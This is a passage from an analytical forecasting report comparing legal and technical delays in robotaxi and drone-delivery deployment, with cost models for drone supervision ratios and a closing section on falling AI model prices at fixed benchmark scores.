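| Texas | September 2017 | December 2022 (Cruise, Austin) | 5 years 3 months |
| California, free rides | May 2018 | February 2022 (Cruise) | 3 years 9 months |
| California, paid rides | November 2020 | June 2022 (Cruise) | 1 year 7 months |
| Wuhan | August 2022 | August 2022 (Baidu) | Under a month |
| New York City | No rules by February 2026 | None | – |
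| London | 15 May 2026 (permit scheme) | None by 1 November 2026 | At least 5½ months |

The law did not determine when the first robotaxi service opened. A company needs only one suitable place that allows it to operate, and Arizona had allowed Waymo to do so for more than two and a half years before the company opened its service there.

Comparing California with Texas helps show how much California's stricter rules delayed deployment. From 2017 Texas let companies run driverless vehicles without a special state permit and stopped its cities from adding their own rules. Yet Waymo was carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2023 and did not open in Austin until 2025. If permits had been the main obstacle, Austin should have come first. California's 2018 rules excluded heavy trucks, but Texas allowed them, and Aurora still did not start driverless trucking there until April 2025.

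California's permit process somewhat delayed paid driverless rides. Cruise applied for permission to charge for them in November 2021 and got it seven months later. Waymo applied in December 2022 and waited eight months. Both companies could give free driverless rides in the meantime. Waymo then took ten more months to open to everyone in San Francisco, so the permit wait can have delayed that opening by at most eight months.

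The Wuhan gap is harder to interpret. Baidu opened its service as soon as it had a permit, which could mean either that the company was ready and waiting for officials, or that officials waited to approve the service until the cars were good enough. The permit covered only five cars, and only in daylight, which suggests that the city still had doubts.

New York is the clearest American case of a driverless service lacking legal permission. Waymo had a permit to test there with a human operator, but the city had no rules for a driverless service, according to Claims Journal (2026). If Waymo's cars were ready to drive in New York without an operator by June 2024, when its San Francisco service opened to everyone, the law had delayed them by 20 months as of February 2026. New York's snow makes that early date doubtful, and if the cars still needed an operator in February 2026, the law had not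 delayed them at all.

### London in 2026

Britain opened a permit scheme for automated passenger services on 15 May 2026, and the scheme allows trials with nobody at the wheel. London may therefore be a less clear case of legal delay than it seemed from Templeton's *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars*, which described three companies as waiting for regulators in June.

*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the process by early September. Uber and the British company Wayve began paid rides on 3 September under a different process. Transport for London (TfL) licensed their cars as private hire vehicles, the category for ordinary minicabs, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel and stay legally responsible for the trip.

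The Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) described the launch as London's first self-driving taxi service. A forecaster who recorded it as driverless would repeat the mistake of counting Tesla's 2025 Austin launch as driverless.

Popa says the reason for having a driver is "legal rather than technical". The licence does require a driver, but Wayve and Uber chose that licence after the driverless scheme had opened. We therefore can't tell from the legal requirement whether the car could have driven without one.

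Baidu already ran driverless cars in China, but it could hardly have been ready for London in June. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reports that the company began road tests there only in late July, through partnerships with Uber and Lyft, and planned to open to the public in 2027.

A legal obstacle remained. The government issues the permits, but TfL must consent to each one, and in October TfL had neither published its guidance on consent nor said when it would (London Assembly Transport Committee, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026). Operators therefore couldn't know exactly what they had to show. The committee wants TfL to consider congestion, wheelchair access, passenger safety and dealings with the emergency services, and a car that never crashed could still fail on several of these.

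The committee also doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. Resolving that doubt requires more evidence, so any time spent gathering it counts as safety validation, even though a permit office imposes the requirement.

On 1 November the Uber and Wayve cars still had licensed drivers, and the government planned full regulations for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). The permit process had therefore delayed a ready operator by at most five and a half months. The lack of any legal route to driverless service before May may have caused a longer delay, but only if an operator was ready by then. The committee's proposed limit on fleet sizes would restrict the scale of services even after the first one opens.

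### Federal limits on cars without controls

American states decide who may drive on their roads, while the federal government sets standards for the vehicle. Those standards were written for human drivers, so they require equipment such as a brake pedal and mirrors. A company that wants to leave that equipment out needs an NHTSA exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

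Waymo needed no such exemption because its cars have steering wheels and pedals (Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*). The federal rules therefore can't explain why Waymo took until 2020 to open its service, or why Tesla kept an employee in its cars, which also had steering wheels.

Federal safety standards did hold back vehicles designed without manual controls. General Motors asked in February 2022 for an exemption for the Origin, a Cruise vehicle with no steering wheel. GM still had no decision when it shelved the Origin 29 months later. When NHTSA announced a faster exemption process in 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy acknowledged that the existing one had been "rightly criticized" for taking years.

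Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received a federal exemption for demonstrations on 6 August 2025 (NHTSA, 2025) and opened free rides in Las Vegas the next month. The short gap suggests that the company was ready and the exemption was the last obstacle. NHTSA permitted a commercial service on 30 July 2026 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The federal rules therefore delayed paid rides by up to ten months, and Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge.

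NHTSA's announcement allows 2,500 vehicles in each of two years, or 5,000 in total, and the exemption expires on 31 July 2028 (Federal Register (2026)). ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) put the limit at 2,500 over the two years.

The cap was far from limiting Zoox, which had 105 vehicles on public roads that summer. Even Waymo added fewer than 1,500 cars between December 2025 and November 2026. But Amazon hopes eventually to build 10,000 robotaxis a year, four times the cap, so a forecast that Zoox or Tesla's Cybercab will be deployed at large scale has to include a change in the rules.

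That change had begun by late 2026. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only to drive themselves (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). In July, its administrator said the agency would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels (Claims Journal, 2026, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*). NHTSA also plans to update its rules on mirrors, lights and displays, and expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary after that.

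Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) objects to NHTSA's plan to adapt its oversight as Zoox's technology develops. Rules written around one company's vehicle could suit its rivals less well, so a forecaster should not assume that every company will get permission at the same time.

Congress was moving more slowly. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would allow cars without manual controls and have NHTSA require every manufacturer to keep a safety case, according to a memo for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). It would also limit what states and cities can regulate, which could open New York to driverless cars and prevent local vetoes like London's. The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11, and one of its two sponsors voted against it (Smart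 Cities Dive, 2026).

In May another House committee advanced a transport bill that includes the first federal framework for driverless trucks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Neither committee vote changed the law, so a forecaster should record both measures as proposals.

### How an incident becomes a legal delay

Permission can also end. In three of the best-known cases, an incident on the road led officials to withdraw it within weeks.

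| Incident | Official response | Who had to stop | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | Arizona suspended Uber's testing after 8 days | Uber | Never resumed in Arizona |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | California suspended its driverless permits after 22 days | Cruise | Never resumed driverless service |
| Baidu, Wuhan, March 2026 | Wuhan service stopped the next day; China reportedly froze new permits in April | Baidu in Wuhan; expansion by every operator | About 4 months in Wuhan, about 3 for permits |

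On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators later also faulted Uber's safety practices and the state's weak oversight. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing but left in place the order he had signed less than three weeks earlier allowing driverless cars. Waymo kept testing in the same suburbs. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May and resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December.

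On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, citing the danger and misleading information from the company. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars in every other state too, including Texas and Arizona. No regulator had ordered it to stop there, so only the stoppage in California was a legal delay.

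On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stalled in the street in Wuhan, injuring nobody. Police blamed a system fault, and passengers got out safely, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). One passenger reported calling customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)).

The official response nevertheless went further than in either American case. Three national agencies told cities to review their robotaxi programmes, and regulators stopped issuing new licences, according to Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, 2026). Companies could keep running the cars they had but could not add more, start new tests or enter new cities. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China suspends new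 autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, The Standard).

The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that some cities had begun issuing permits again by late July, after a national review ended in June. Baidu's cars returned to parts of Wuhan in early August, in what FintecDaily described as a limited restart on suburban roads. Users in one district completed trips, while others in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. A forecaster who recorded only that service resumed in August would miss the reduction in operating domain.

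The three-month permit freeze is hard to find in the annual figures. Pony.ai's fleet almost tripled between November 2025 and September 2026, a period that includes the whole freeze. The company may have added cars before and after the freeze, used permits it already had, or grown abroad. A short pause in permits can disrupt a company's plans without much changing a year-end forecast.

California's freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 was narrower. The state called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026) but let them keep operating on city streets. Waymo announced its own pause on 17 November (CNA, *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban*, 2026), and like Cruise's, it covered more places than the state's order.

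In these cases, there was no simple link between the harm and the length of the delay. A forecaster should ask whether the regulator can stop one company or tends to stop them all. In the American cases a rival could continue, so stopping one company might change which company deployed first in a city without changing the date much. In China, a fault in Baidu's cars delayed expansion by Pony.ai and WeRide too.

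### When law and reliability are hard to separate

A fair criticism of this method is that law and reliability are not independent. Officials write rules in response to how well the cars perform. Companies also go first to places that will allow them, so the places with early permission are not a random sample. Waymo found both a welcoming governor and wide, dry streets around Phoenix, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much each helped.

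A company with only enough engineers to open one city at a time leaves every other permissive city waiting. Some of Texas's five-year gap therefore reflects a decision to work elsewhere first, so it is an upper limit on how long the technology itself took. Following one operator through many places is more informative than comparing states. According to Claims Journal, Waymo says it can go from mapping a city to paid rides in months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state lacks rules. Waymo has an interest in blaming the rules, but its eight new cities in nine months of 2026 support its claim that it can launch in months.

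If a rule responds to performance and a better car would have received permission sooner, the delay belongs under reliability or safety validation, even though a regulator imposed it. California's freeway ban is an example, because Waymo would have kept its access if its cars had stayed out of closed lanes. Baidu's four months in Wuhan belong in the same category.

Other delays would have happened no matter how well the cars drove. TfL's lack of guidance held up applicants regardless of their quality. Pony.ai and WeRide could not get new permits for about three months because of a fault in another company's cars. In late 2024, Chinese regulators had already frozen approvals for several months to calm public fears about taxi drivers' jobs, according to The Star. Better software would not have ended that freeze and might have increased those fears.

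Some delays cannot be clearly classed as legal or technical. Cruise lost its permits because of what its car did and what the company told officials afterwards, and nobody can say how long the suspension would have lasted if the company had been frank. The legal delay in such cases is best recorded as a range, from zero to the full length of the stoppage.

A forecaster can then add the legal delay to the estimated date of readiness. Suppose an operator was ready for London and applied on 15 May 2026, the first possible day. If London took seven or eight months, as California did to decide on fares, the permit would come between mid-December 2026 and mid-January 2027. TfL had still not published its guidance in October, so a later date was more likely. It could be much later, since General Motors waited 29 months without an answer.

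## Repeating the test on drones

The effects of cost and law are hard to separate for road vehicles, because regulators often respond to how well the cars drive. Drones allow a sharper test because, since the early 2010s, buyers in most countries have been able to get similar motors, batteries and sensors at similar prices, while the rules and the uses have differed greatly. If cheap parts determined when drones were deployed, every use should have spread at about the same time.

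### Parts that phones made cheap

A drone with four rotors stays level only if a computer adjusts the speed of each rotor many times a second. The computer relies on gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure rotation and acceleration. Phone makers bought hundreds of millions of tiny silicon versions of these sensors. In 2010 the research firm iSuppli took apart an iPhone 4 and estimated that the gyroscope cost $2.60, the accelerometer 65 cents, the main camera $9.75 and the processor $10.75. These parts total just under $24, so later price falls could save a drone maker very little.

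Batteries started out more expensive. BloombergNEF, another research firm, found that packs for electric cars fell from more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $137 in 2020, or about 19 per cent a year. A camera drone of 2015 stored around 0.07 kilowatt-hours, so its battery would have cost about $77 at the 2010 price and $10 at the 2020 price. Small packs cost more per kilowatt-hour than car packs, but the saving was still modest.

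Prices of complete consumer drones are easy to find, because shops advertised them.

| Drone | Launch | US price | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot AR.Drone | 2010 | $299 | Low-resolution camera, no satellite positioning |
| DJI Phantom | 2013 | $679 | Satellite positioning, no camera |
| DJI Phantom 2 Vision+ | 2014 | $1,299 | Satellite positioning and stabilised camera |
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | 2015 | $799 | The same, with sharper video |
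| DJI Mavic Mini | 2019 | $399 | The same, in a much lighter drone |
| DJI Mini 4K | 2024 | $299 | The same, with 4K video |

A drone with satellite positioning and a stabilised camera cost $1,299 in 2014 and $299 in 2024, a fall of 14 per cent a year, and the later one took better pictures. Holding the specification fixed in this way gives a fairer measure than comparing the first price with the last, which would show no fall in 14 years.

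### Four uses, four dates

| Use | Who controls the flight | First service | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera drones | A person steers, software keeps the drone level | 2010 | About 1.1 million hobby drones in the US by the end of 2016 |
| Medical delivery in Rwanda | Software flies the route, staff monitor | October 2016 | A national hospital network within a few years |
| US home delivery | Software flies the route, staff monitor | October 2019 | Amazon alone expects a million deliveries in 2026 |
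| War in Ukraine | Mostly a person steering by video | 2022 | About 2.2 million drones built in 2024 |

Camera drones spread soon after they became affordable. In December 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring hobbyists to register, and nearly 300,000 owners did so within a month. Buyers flew the drones themselves for fun, so nobody had to pay for labour.

Ukraine's production grew even faster. In December 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that the country would build a million drones the following year. Officials later counted about 2.2 million, and the defence ministry planned to buy around 4.5 million in 2025. Many cost a few hundred dollars each. Cheap parts made production on this scale possible, but most of the drones still needed their own pilots, whom the army was willing to provide.

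Zipline, a Californian company, began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016. Its small aeroplanes flew themselves far beyond their operators' sight and dropped packages by parachute, while staff monitored them from a base. Rwanda's government wanted the service, paid for it and opened the airspace.

American parcel delivery came last, although Amazon had announced it first. In December 2013 its founder, Jeff Bezos, said on television that drones might deliver parcels in four or five years. Alphabet's Wing opened the country's first regular drone delivery service to homes in October 2019, in Virginia. Amazon began drone deliveries in California and Texas in December 2022, nine years after its announcement.

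The comparison has limits because the aircraft differed. According to the encyclopedia article *Amazon Prime Air*, Amazon's drones cost $146,000 each to build in 2022, more than a hundred times as much as a good camera drone. Phone parts had not made delivery drones cheap, because a company flying over houses also needs backup systems, custom airframes and engineering staff, and spreads their cost over few aircraft.

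### The American rules, in order

Congress told the FAA in 2012 to bring drones into the national airspace. The rules then came in five stages.

| Rule | Date | What it allowed | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case exemptions | From September 2014 | Commercial flight within sight, by a licensed pilot | Manuals and an argument that each operation would be safe |
| Part 107 | August 2016 | Commercial flight within sight, under 55 pounds and generally below 400 feet | A written test for the pilot, none for the aircraft |
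| Air-carrier certificates (Part 135) | From April 2019 | Carrying other people's goods for pay beyond sight | Manuals, training, inspections and demonstration flights |
| BVLOS waivers and exemptions | More widely from 2023 | Flight without observers in approved places | Detection equipment, simulation and test flights |
| Part 108 | Proposed August 2025 | Routine BVLOS flight | Tests against industry standards, plus review of the operator |

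Part 107 required little evidence of safety because its limits reduced the harm a drone could do. Drones had to be light, fly low, and stay away from bystanders and within their pilot's sight. One person could not fly several at once. The FAA could waive many of its limits, but it would not waive the line-of-sight rule for companies carrying other people's goods for pay, so delivery firms had to qualify as small airlines. That meant adapting rules written for aircraft with crews on board.

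Even then, many operators had to post observers on the ground to watch for other aircraft. The FAA let Zipline stop using observers in September 2023, when the company had made 750,000 deliveries and flown 50 million autonomous miles, mostly abroad (Daleo, *Flying*). Wing got a similar exemption that December. Its drones pick up position signals from other aircraft and also use separate detect-and-avoid technology (AVweb, *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*).

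In 2024 the FAA let both companies share the airspace around Dallas without observers. They had started in 2023 with simulations of their traffic management system and then made thousands of live test flights, 50SKYSHADES reports.

Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case work. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a permit for smaller, lower-risk operations and a certificate for larger or riskier ones. Manufacturers would test drones against industry standards instead of seeking traditional airworthiness certificates. Certificate holders would need a safety management system and a training programme. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a delivery company with only a permit could use at most 100 drones, and only over less populated areas, so any large service would need the certificate.

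Congress gave the FAA until September 2024 to propose the rule, but the agency did so only on 7 August 2025. A June 2025 executive order required a final rule by February 2026, and the FAA missed that deadline too. It sent the final text for White House review on 10 July (Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for the final rule (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

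DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, attributes the delay to a dispute over right of way. Under the proposal, drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but in some areas crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones. A drone can pick up a broadcast with a cheap receiver, but it needs cameras, radar or microphones to detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. The final wording will therefore affect which parts a drone needs, and a forecaster can't price them until the rule is settled.

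### Where the law held deployment back

The clearest evidence comes from one type of drone under two sets of rules. In early 2016 an American could fly a $799 Phantom over a field for fun, but a photographer who charged for the same flight needed an exemption. The FAA granted roughly 5,500 exemptions before Part 107 replaced them. It estimated that the commercial fleet then grew from 42,000 drones at the end of 2016 to about 277,000 two years later. Prices were falling too, but not fast enough to explain a more than sixfold rise. Some of the growth must have come from owners registering drones they had already been using for work.

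Zipline allows a comparison across countries. It was flying drones beyond its operators' sight in Rwanda in October 2016 and began American deliveries in May 2020, under an emergency waiver in North Carolina. American rules delayed the company by at most about three and a half years, by the permission-to-service method used for robotaxis. The true delay was probably shorter, because American skies are busier, so the company had more to prove there, and because a Rwandan hospital waiting for blood gained more from a drone than an American hospital served by good roads.

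The rules explain less of Amazon's delay. Wing opened its service more than three years earlier under the same regulator. Amazon got its air-carrier certificate in August 2020 and took another 28 months to start delivering. It still needed other approvals during that time, partly because it had chosen to build a drone that weighed more than 80 pounds loaded, compared with about 15 for Wing's.

### One operator per drone, or one per twenty

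McKinsey's *Drones take to the sky, potentially disrupting last-mile delivery* estimated that labour made up as much as 95 per cent of the cost of a drone delivery. In most countries an operator could watch only one drone at a time, and a second person had to watch the sky. Talking Logistics' *How Much Would You Pay for Drone Delivery?* (2024) quotes the resulting cost of a drone delivery as $13.50, compared with $1.90 for delivery by a van carrying 100 parcels and $3 by an electric car carrying five. If each employee watched 20 drones, the drone delivery would cost $1.80.

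Two of those figures are enough to recover a simple formula. Let n be the number of drones per employee, W the cost of supervision when n is 1, and F everything else:

cost per delivery = F + W/n

Setting the cost at $13.50 for one drone and $1.80 for twenty gives W = $12.32 and F = $1.18.

| Drones per employee | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|
| 1 | $13.50 |
| 2 | $7.34 |
| 4 | $4.26 |
| 7 | $2.94 |
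| 18 | $1.86 |
| 20 | $1.80 |
| 50 | $1.43 |

The drone becomes cheaper than the electric car at seven drones per employee and cheaper than the full van at 18. Most of the saving comes from the first few added drones. Going from one drone per employee to two saves more than $6, while going from 20 to 50 saves 37 cents.

McKinsey's figures don't show the price of the aircraft separately, so this example uses invented costs. An operator costs $30 an hour and each delivery takes 20 minutes of flying, so supervision costs $10 per delivery if each operator supervises one drone and 50 cents if each supervises twenty. Each aircraft lasts 10,000 deliveries. Loading, repairs, energy and insurance add $1 per delivery.

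| Price of the aircraft | One drone per operator | Twenty per operator |
|---|---|---|
| $146,000 | $25.60 | $16.10 |
| $10,000 | $12.00 | $2.50 |
| $1,000 | $11.10 | $1.60 |
| Free | $11.00 | $1.50 |

Getting a $10,000 drone for free would save $1 a delivery, while the change in supervision would save $9.50. The change in supervision saves more than a free aircraft would as long as the aircraft costs less than $95,000. Amazon's drone cost $146,000, so Amazon needed a cheaper aircraft as well as a better supervision ratio.

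The best-known cost forecast also depended on how many drones each operator could fly. In the mid-2010s ARK Invest calculated that Amazon could deliver a package by drone for 88 cents, at 400 million packages a year. The logistics company Flexport lists the assumptions, which included 6,000 operators earning $50,000 each and permission for each operator to fly 10 to 12 drones out of sight. Wages therefore came to $300 million of the $350 million in yearly operating costs, or 75 cents a package. With one drone per operator instead of 11, wages alone would have been $8.25 a package. In ARK's own sensitivity test, labour was the only variable that had much effect, but American rules at the time did not permit that many drones per operator.

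ARK also underestimated the cost of hardware. It assumed that $130 million of capital would cover 30,000 drones, which allows at most about $4,300 for each. Amazon was paying about 34 times that in 2022. Flexport also objected that ARK compared drone delivery with the $12.92 that the parcel carrier UPS charged consumers, when adding one more parcel to an existing van route cost UPS perhaps $2.

Regulators have begun to raise the ratio of drones to pilots, mostly outside parcel delivery. Matternet, a Californian drone company, asked the FAA for three drones per pilot, collected data for two years, and in 2023 received a waiver for 20 (DroneDJ (2023)). The waiver covered only its test site and still required an observer (Dronestagram (2023)). The FAA has since let one pilot fly four of Skydio's drones (DroneXL (2026)) and, for another company, six security drones (Design Development Today's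 *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*). Australia's regulator has gone furthest, allowing Wing one pilot for every 50 drones in Logan City, according to JLW Newsletter's *Logistics & Drone Delivery*. Part 108 as proposed sets no general ratio, and the FAA would judge plans for one pilot to fly several drones case by case.

How many drones one operator can safely watch depends on how often the drones need help. Suppose one operator watches 20 drones, and each independently needs attention 1 per cent of the time. Two or more will need it at once about 1.7 per cent of the time. If each needs attention 5 per cent of the time, that rises to 26 per cent. Bad weather can also affect every drone together, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars. Whether a limit of one drone per operator is a legal barrier or a sensible precaution may therefore depend on how reliable a company's drones are. The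 FAA's main question about Skydio's request was the pilot's workload.

### Scoring the drone forecasts

The outcomes for the FAA's forecasts below are its own later estimates of the fleet, which it based largely on registrations.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, 2013 | 7,500 small commercial drones within five years | About 277,000 at the end of 2018 | 37 times too low |
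| FAA, 2016 | 2.7 million commercial drones sold in 2020 | A total fleet of 488,000 that year | More than 5 times too high |
| FAA, 2016 | Up to 4.3 million hobby drones sold in 2020 | A total fleet of about 1.4 million | About 3 times too high |
| FAA, 2017 | 442,000 commercial drones in 2021 | 622,000 | 29% too low |
| FAA, 2017 | 3.55 million hobby drones in 2021 | About 1.6 million | 2.2 times too high |
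| Bezos, 2013 | Parcel delivery in four or five years | Wing in 2019, Amazon in 2022 | 1–2 years early for any company, 4–5 for Amazon |
| ARK, mid-2010s | 88 cents a package | Amazon expected $63 in 2025 | About 70 times too low |
| Amazon, 2023 | 10,000 deliveries that year | Under 3,000 in its first decade | At least 3 times too high |
| Amazon | 500 million packages a year by 2029 | About 1 million expected in 2026 | Not yet due |

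The FAA's 2013 forecast was too low, probably because the agency didn't foresee that a consumer drone would be good enough for surveyors and film crews, or that Part 107 would let almost anyone fly one for pay. Its 2016 forecast for hobby drones was too high. The FAA expected sales to keep climbing, but many people who wanted a drone already had one. The 2017 forecast for commercial drones was the most accurate in the table, and by then the FAA knew the rules and had several months of registrations under them.

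The $63 figure was an internal projection, and Amazon has not published what a delivery actually costs. *Amazon Prime Air* gives it as the cost Amazon expected per delivery in 2025, down from at least $484 in 2022. Molla's *Amazon drone delivery costs customers $9.99 but Amazon a lot more* describes it as a loss, which would make the cost higher. The count of under 3,000 deliveries comes from a critical website, bad.technology's *Amazon Prime Air*, though Molla reports that Amazon still spoke only of "thousands" after it expanded to Arizona in late 2024.

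### Delivery volumes in 2026

| Company | Deliveries |
|---|---|
| Zipline | More than 2.5 million in total by July 2026, a million of them in the previous year |
| Amazon | Hundreds of thousands in 2026 by September |
| Wing | More than 750,000 in total by January 2026 |
| Meituan (China) | More than 450,000 in total by the end of 2024 |

The Zipline figures come from *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026), and the Amazon figure comes from Fortune. The figures are from different dates, and Meituan's total in particular is old, so the table doesn't rank the companies. Zipline's total also includes many medical flights in Africa, which are weak evidence of demand for takeaway food in Texas.

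Claims about drone growth need the same checks as claims about robotaxis. In January 2026 Zipline's chief executive described volume growth of 15 per cent a week (TBPN Digest's *Zipline raises $600M at $7.6B valuation, launches EV3 aircraft* (2026)). If that rate had continued, weekly volume would have grown 33-fold by mid-July. But Zipline (2026) announced its two-millionth delivery on 21 January and had passed 2.5 million by July, so it made roughly half a million deliveries in those six months, about as many as in the six months before. The 15 per cent may have described only Zipline's American business, which was still small. The company as a whole did not sustain that rate.

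Investors expect much more. Zipline raised $1.5 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $21.5 billion (The STAT Trade Times, *Zipline raises $1.5bn to expand US drone delivery network*, 2026). Zipline and Uber are aiming for a million deliveries a day by the end of 2029 (Chen, *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership*, 2026). Zipline averaged about 2,700 a day in the year to July, so its volume would have to double roughly every five months. Amazon's 2029 target would require its volume to double every four months from a million a year.

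Amazon also had 11 delivery sites in the summer and plans to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026. PPC Land points out that sites and towns are different units. One site covers about 175 square miles and can include dozens of small towns, so a few new sites could greatly increase the number of towns reached.

### Obstacles where drones could already fly

Permission to fly has not guaranteed that drones fly often. In an environmental review for six Florida sites, Amazon projected up to 1,000 flights a day from each (FAA). SentiSense's *Amazon targets rollout of Prime Air drone deliveries* says the company expects to make a million deliveries in 2026, which would average about 250 a day from each of 11 sites. Some of those sites opened during the year and bad weather grounds drones, so weak demand can't explain the whole gap. A limit on flights can't explain it all either, if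 the other sites have similar limits.

Evidence of demand for drone delivery is mixed. In a survey reported by McKinsey (2023), 56 per cent of consumers said they would choose a drone if it was faster and cost no more. This doesn't show how much extra they would pay for speed. Amazon charged Prime members $9.99 a delivery in 2024. By September 2026 it charged them $2.99, or nothing on orders of $50 or more. The lower fee may reflect lower costs, or Amazon may need it to attract enough orders to keep the drones busy. Zipline says that half the homes in one Dallas neighbourhood have ordered from it, but that figure doesn't distinguish households that tried the service once from those that order every week.

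Low demand also reduces the saving from having one operator supervise many drones. In the invented example, an operator who is allowed to supervise 20 drones but has orders for only five costs $2 a delivery instead of 50 cents. A company gets the full saving from a change in the rule only if it has enough customers within range of its base.

Payload and range rule out some of those customers. Amazon's drones fly no more than about seven miles and carry up to five pounds, which Amazon says covers about 60 per cent of the items people order most often. They mostly serve suburbs, away from tall buildings. A van driver can walk a parcel to shared courtyards, parking lots and blocks of flats, but *Uber wants a million autonomous drone deliveries a day* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the aircraft is now the easier part of drone delivery and that these places will be harder.

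Neighbours object to the noise even when they order nothing. Wing had official permission for a trial in Bonython, a suburb of Canberra, in 2018, but complaints led the local legislature to hold an inquiry. Zipline says its newest aircraft is eight decibels quieter and costs half as much to make. That reduces sound power by about 84 per cent, though the perceived loudness falls by somewhat less than half. If residents' tolerance for noise limits the number of flights, making drones quieter could allow more growth than making them cheaper.

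Crashes have interrupted services that already had approval. In December 2024 two of Amazon's newest drones crashed at its Oregon test site after their lidar misread their height in rain and the motors cut out in the air. Cheap lidar did not prevent these crashes. In October 2025 two more drones, which had permission to fly, hit a stationary construction crane in Arizona, and Amazon paused its service there while federal agencies investigated.

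## Measuring what an AI agent's work costs as model prices fall

In the earlier example of a $10,000 delivery drone, having each operator supervise more drones saved far more than getting the aircraft for free. Similarly, whoever uses an AI agent pays for the model and often also pays a person to check the result. Model prices have fallen much faster than lidar prices did, so a forecaster needs to know what share of the total cost goes to the model.

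### The price of a fixed score

Developers charge for AI models by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Input tokens, which the model reads, usually cost less than output tokens, which it writes. Epoch AI, a research group, studied these prices in 2025. It chose scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks. For each score, it selected the models that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model that had reached it. It then fitted an exponential trend to their prices, counting three input tokens for every output token.

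The original GPT-4, for example, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 cost 12 cents and scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4 on those questions falls by a factor of 40 a year, though a line from the first price to the last gives a factor of only 27. Across all the benchmarks and scores, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, with a median of 50. The fastest trend, for matching GPT-4o on the science questions, is based on four models released within seven months, so its yearly rate is an extrapolation.

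That study left out reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included them and multiplied each model's prices by the tokens it used to get the cost of running the whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On the science questions, it fell about 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

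SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, is the closest of their benchmarks to an agent's work. Their estimate for it was a factor of 4.7, but this came from 13 data points and has a 90 per cent interval of 0.7 to 32, so the cost of a given coding score may not have fallen at all.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also put the overall fall at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year and acknowledged weaknesses in the group's 2025 estimate, including that developers may tune cheap models to do well on benchmarks. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to be more brittle in general use, so equal scores may not mean equal quality. The same problem arose with the Puck lidar, which had a quarter as many beams as the sensor it replaced.

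List prices fall much more slowly if performance isn't held fixed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years within the economy tier and every 1.55 years within the mid-tier.

| Source | What it tracks | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | 9–900 times, median 50 |
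| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5–10 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost of reaching a fixed capability | Roughly 5–10 times |
| Du | Price per token within a price tier | 1.6–1.9 times |

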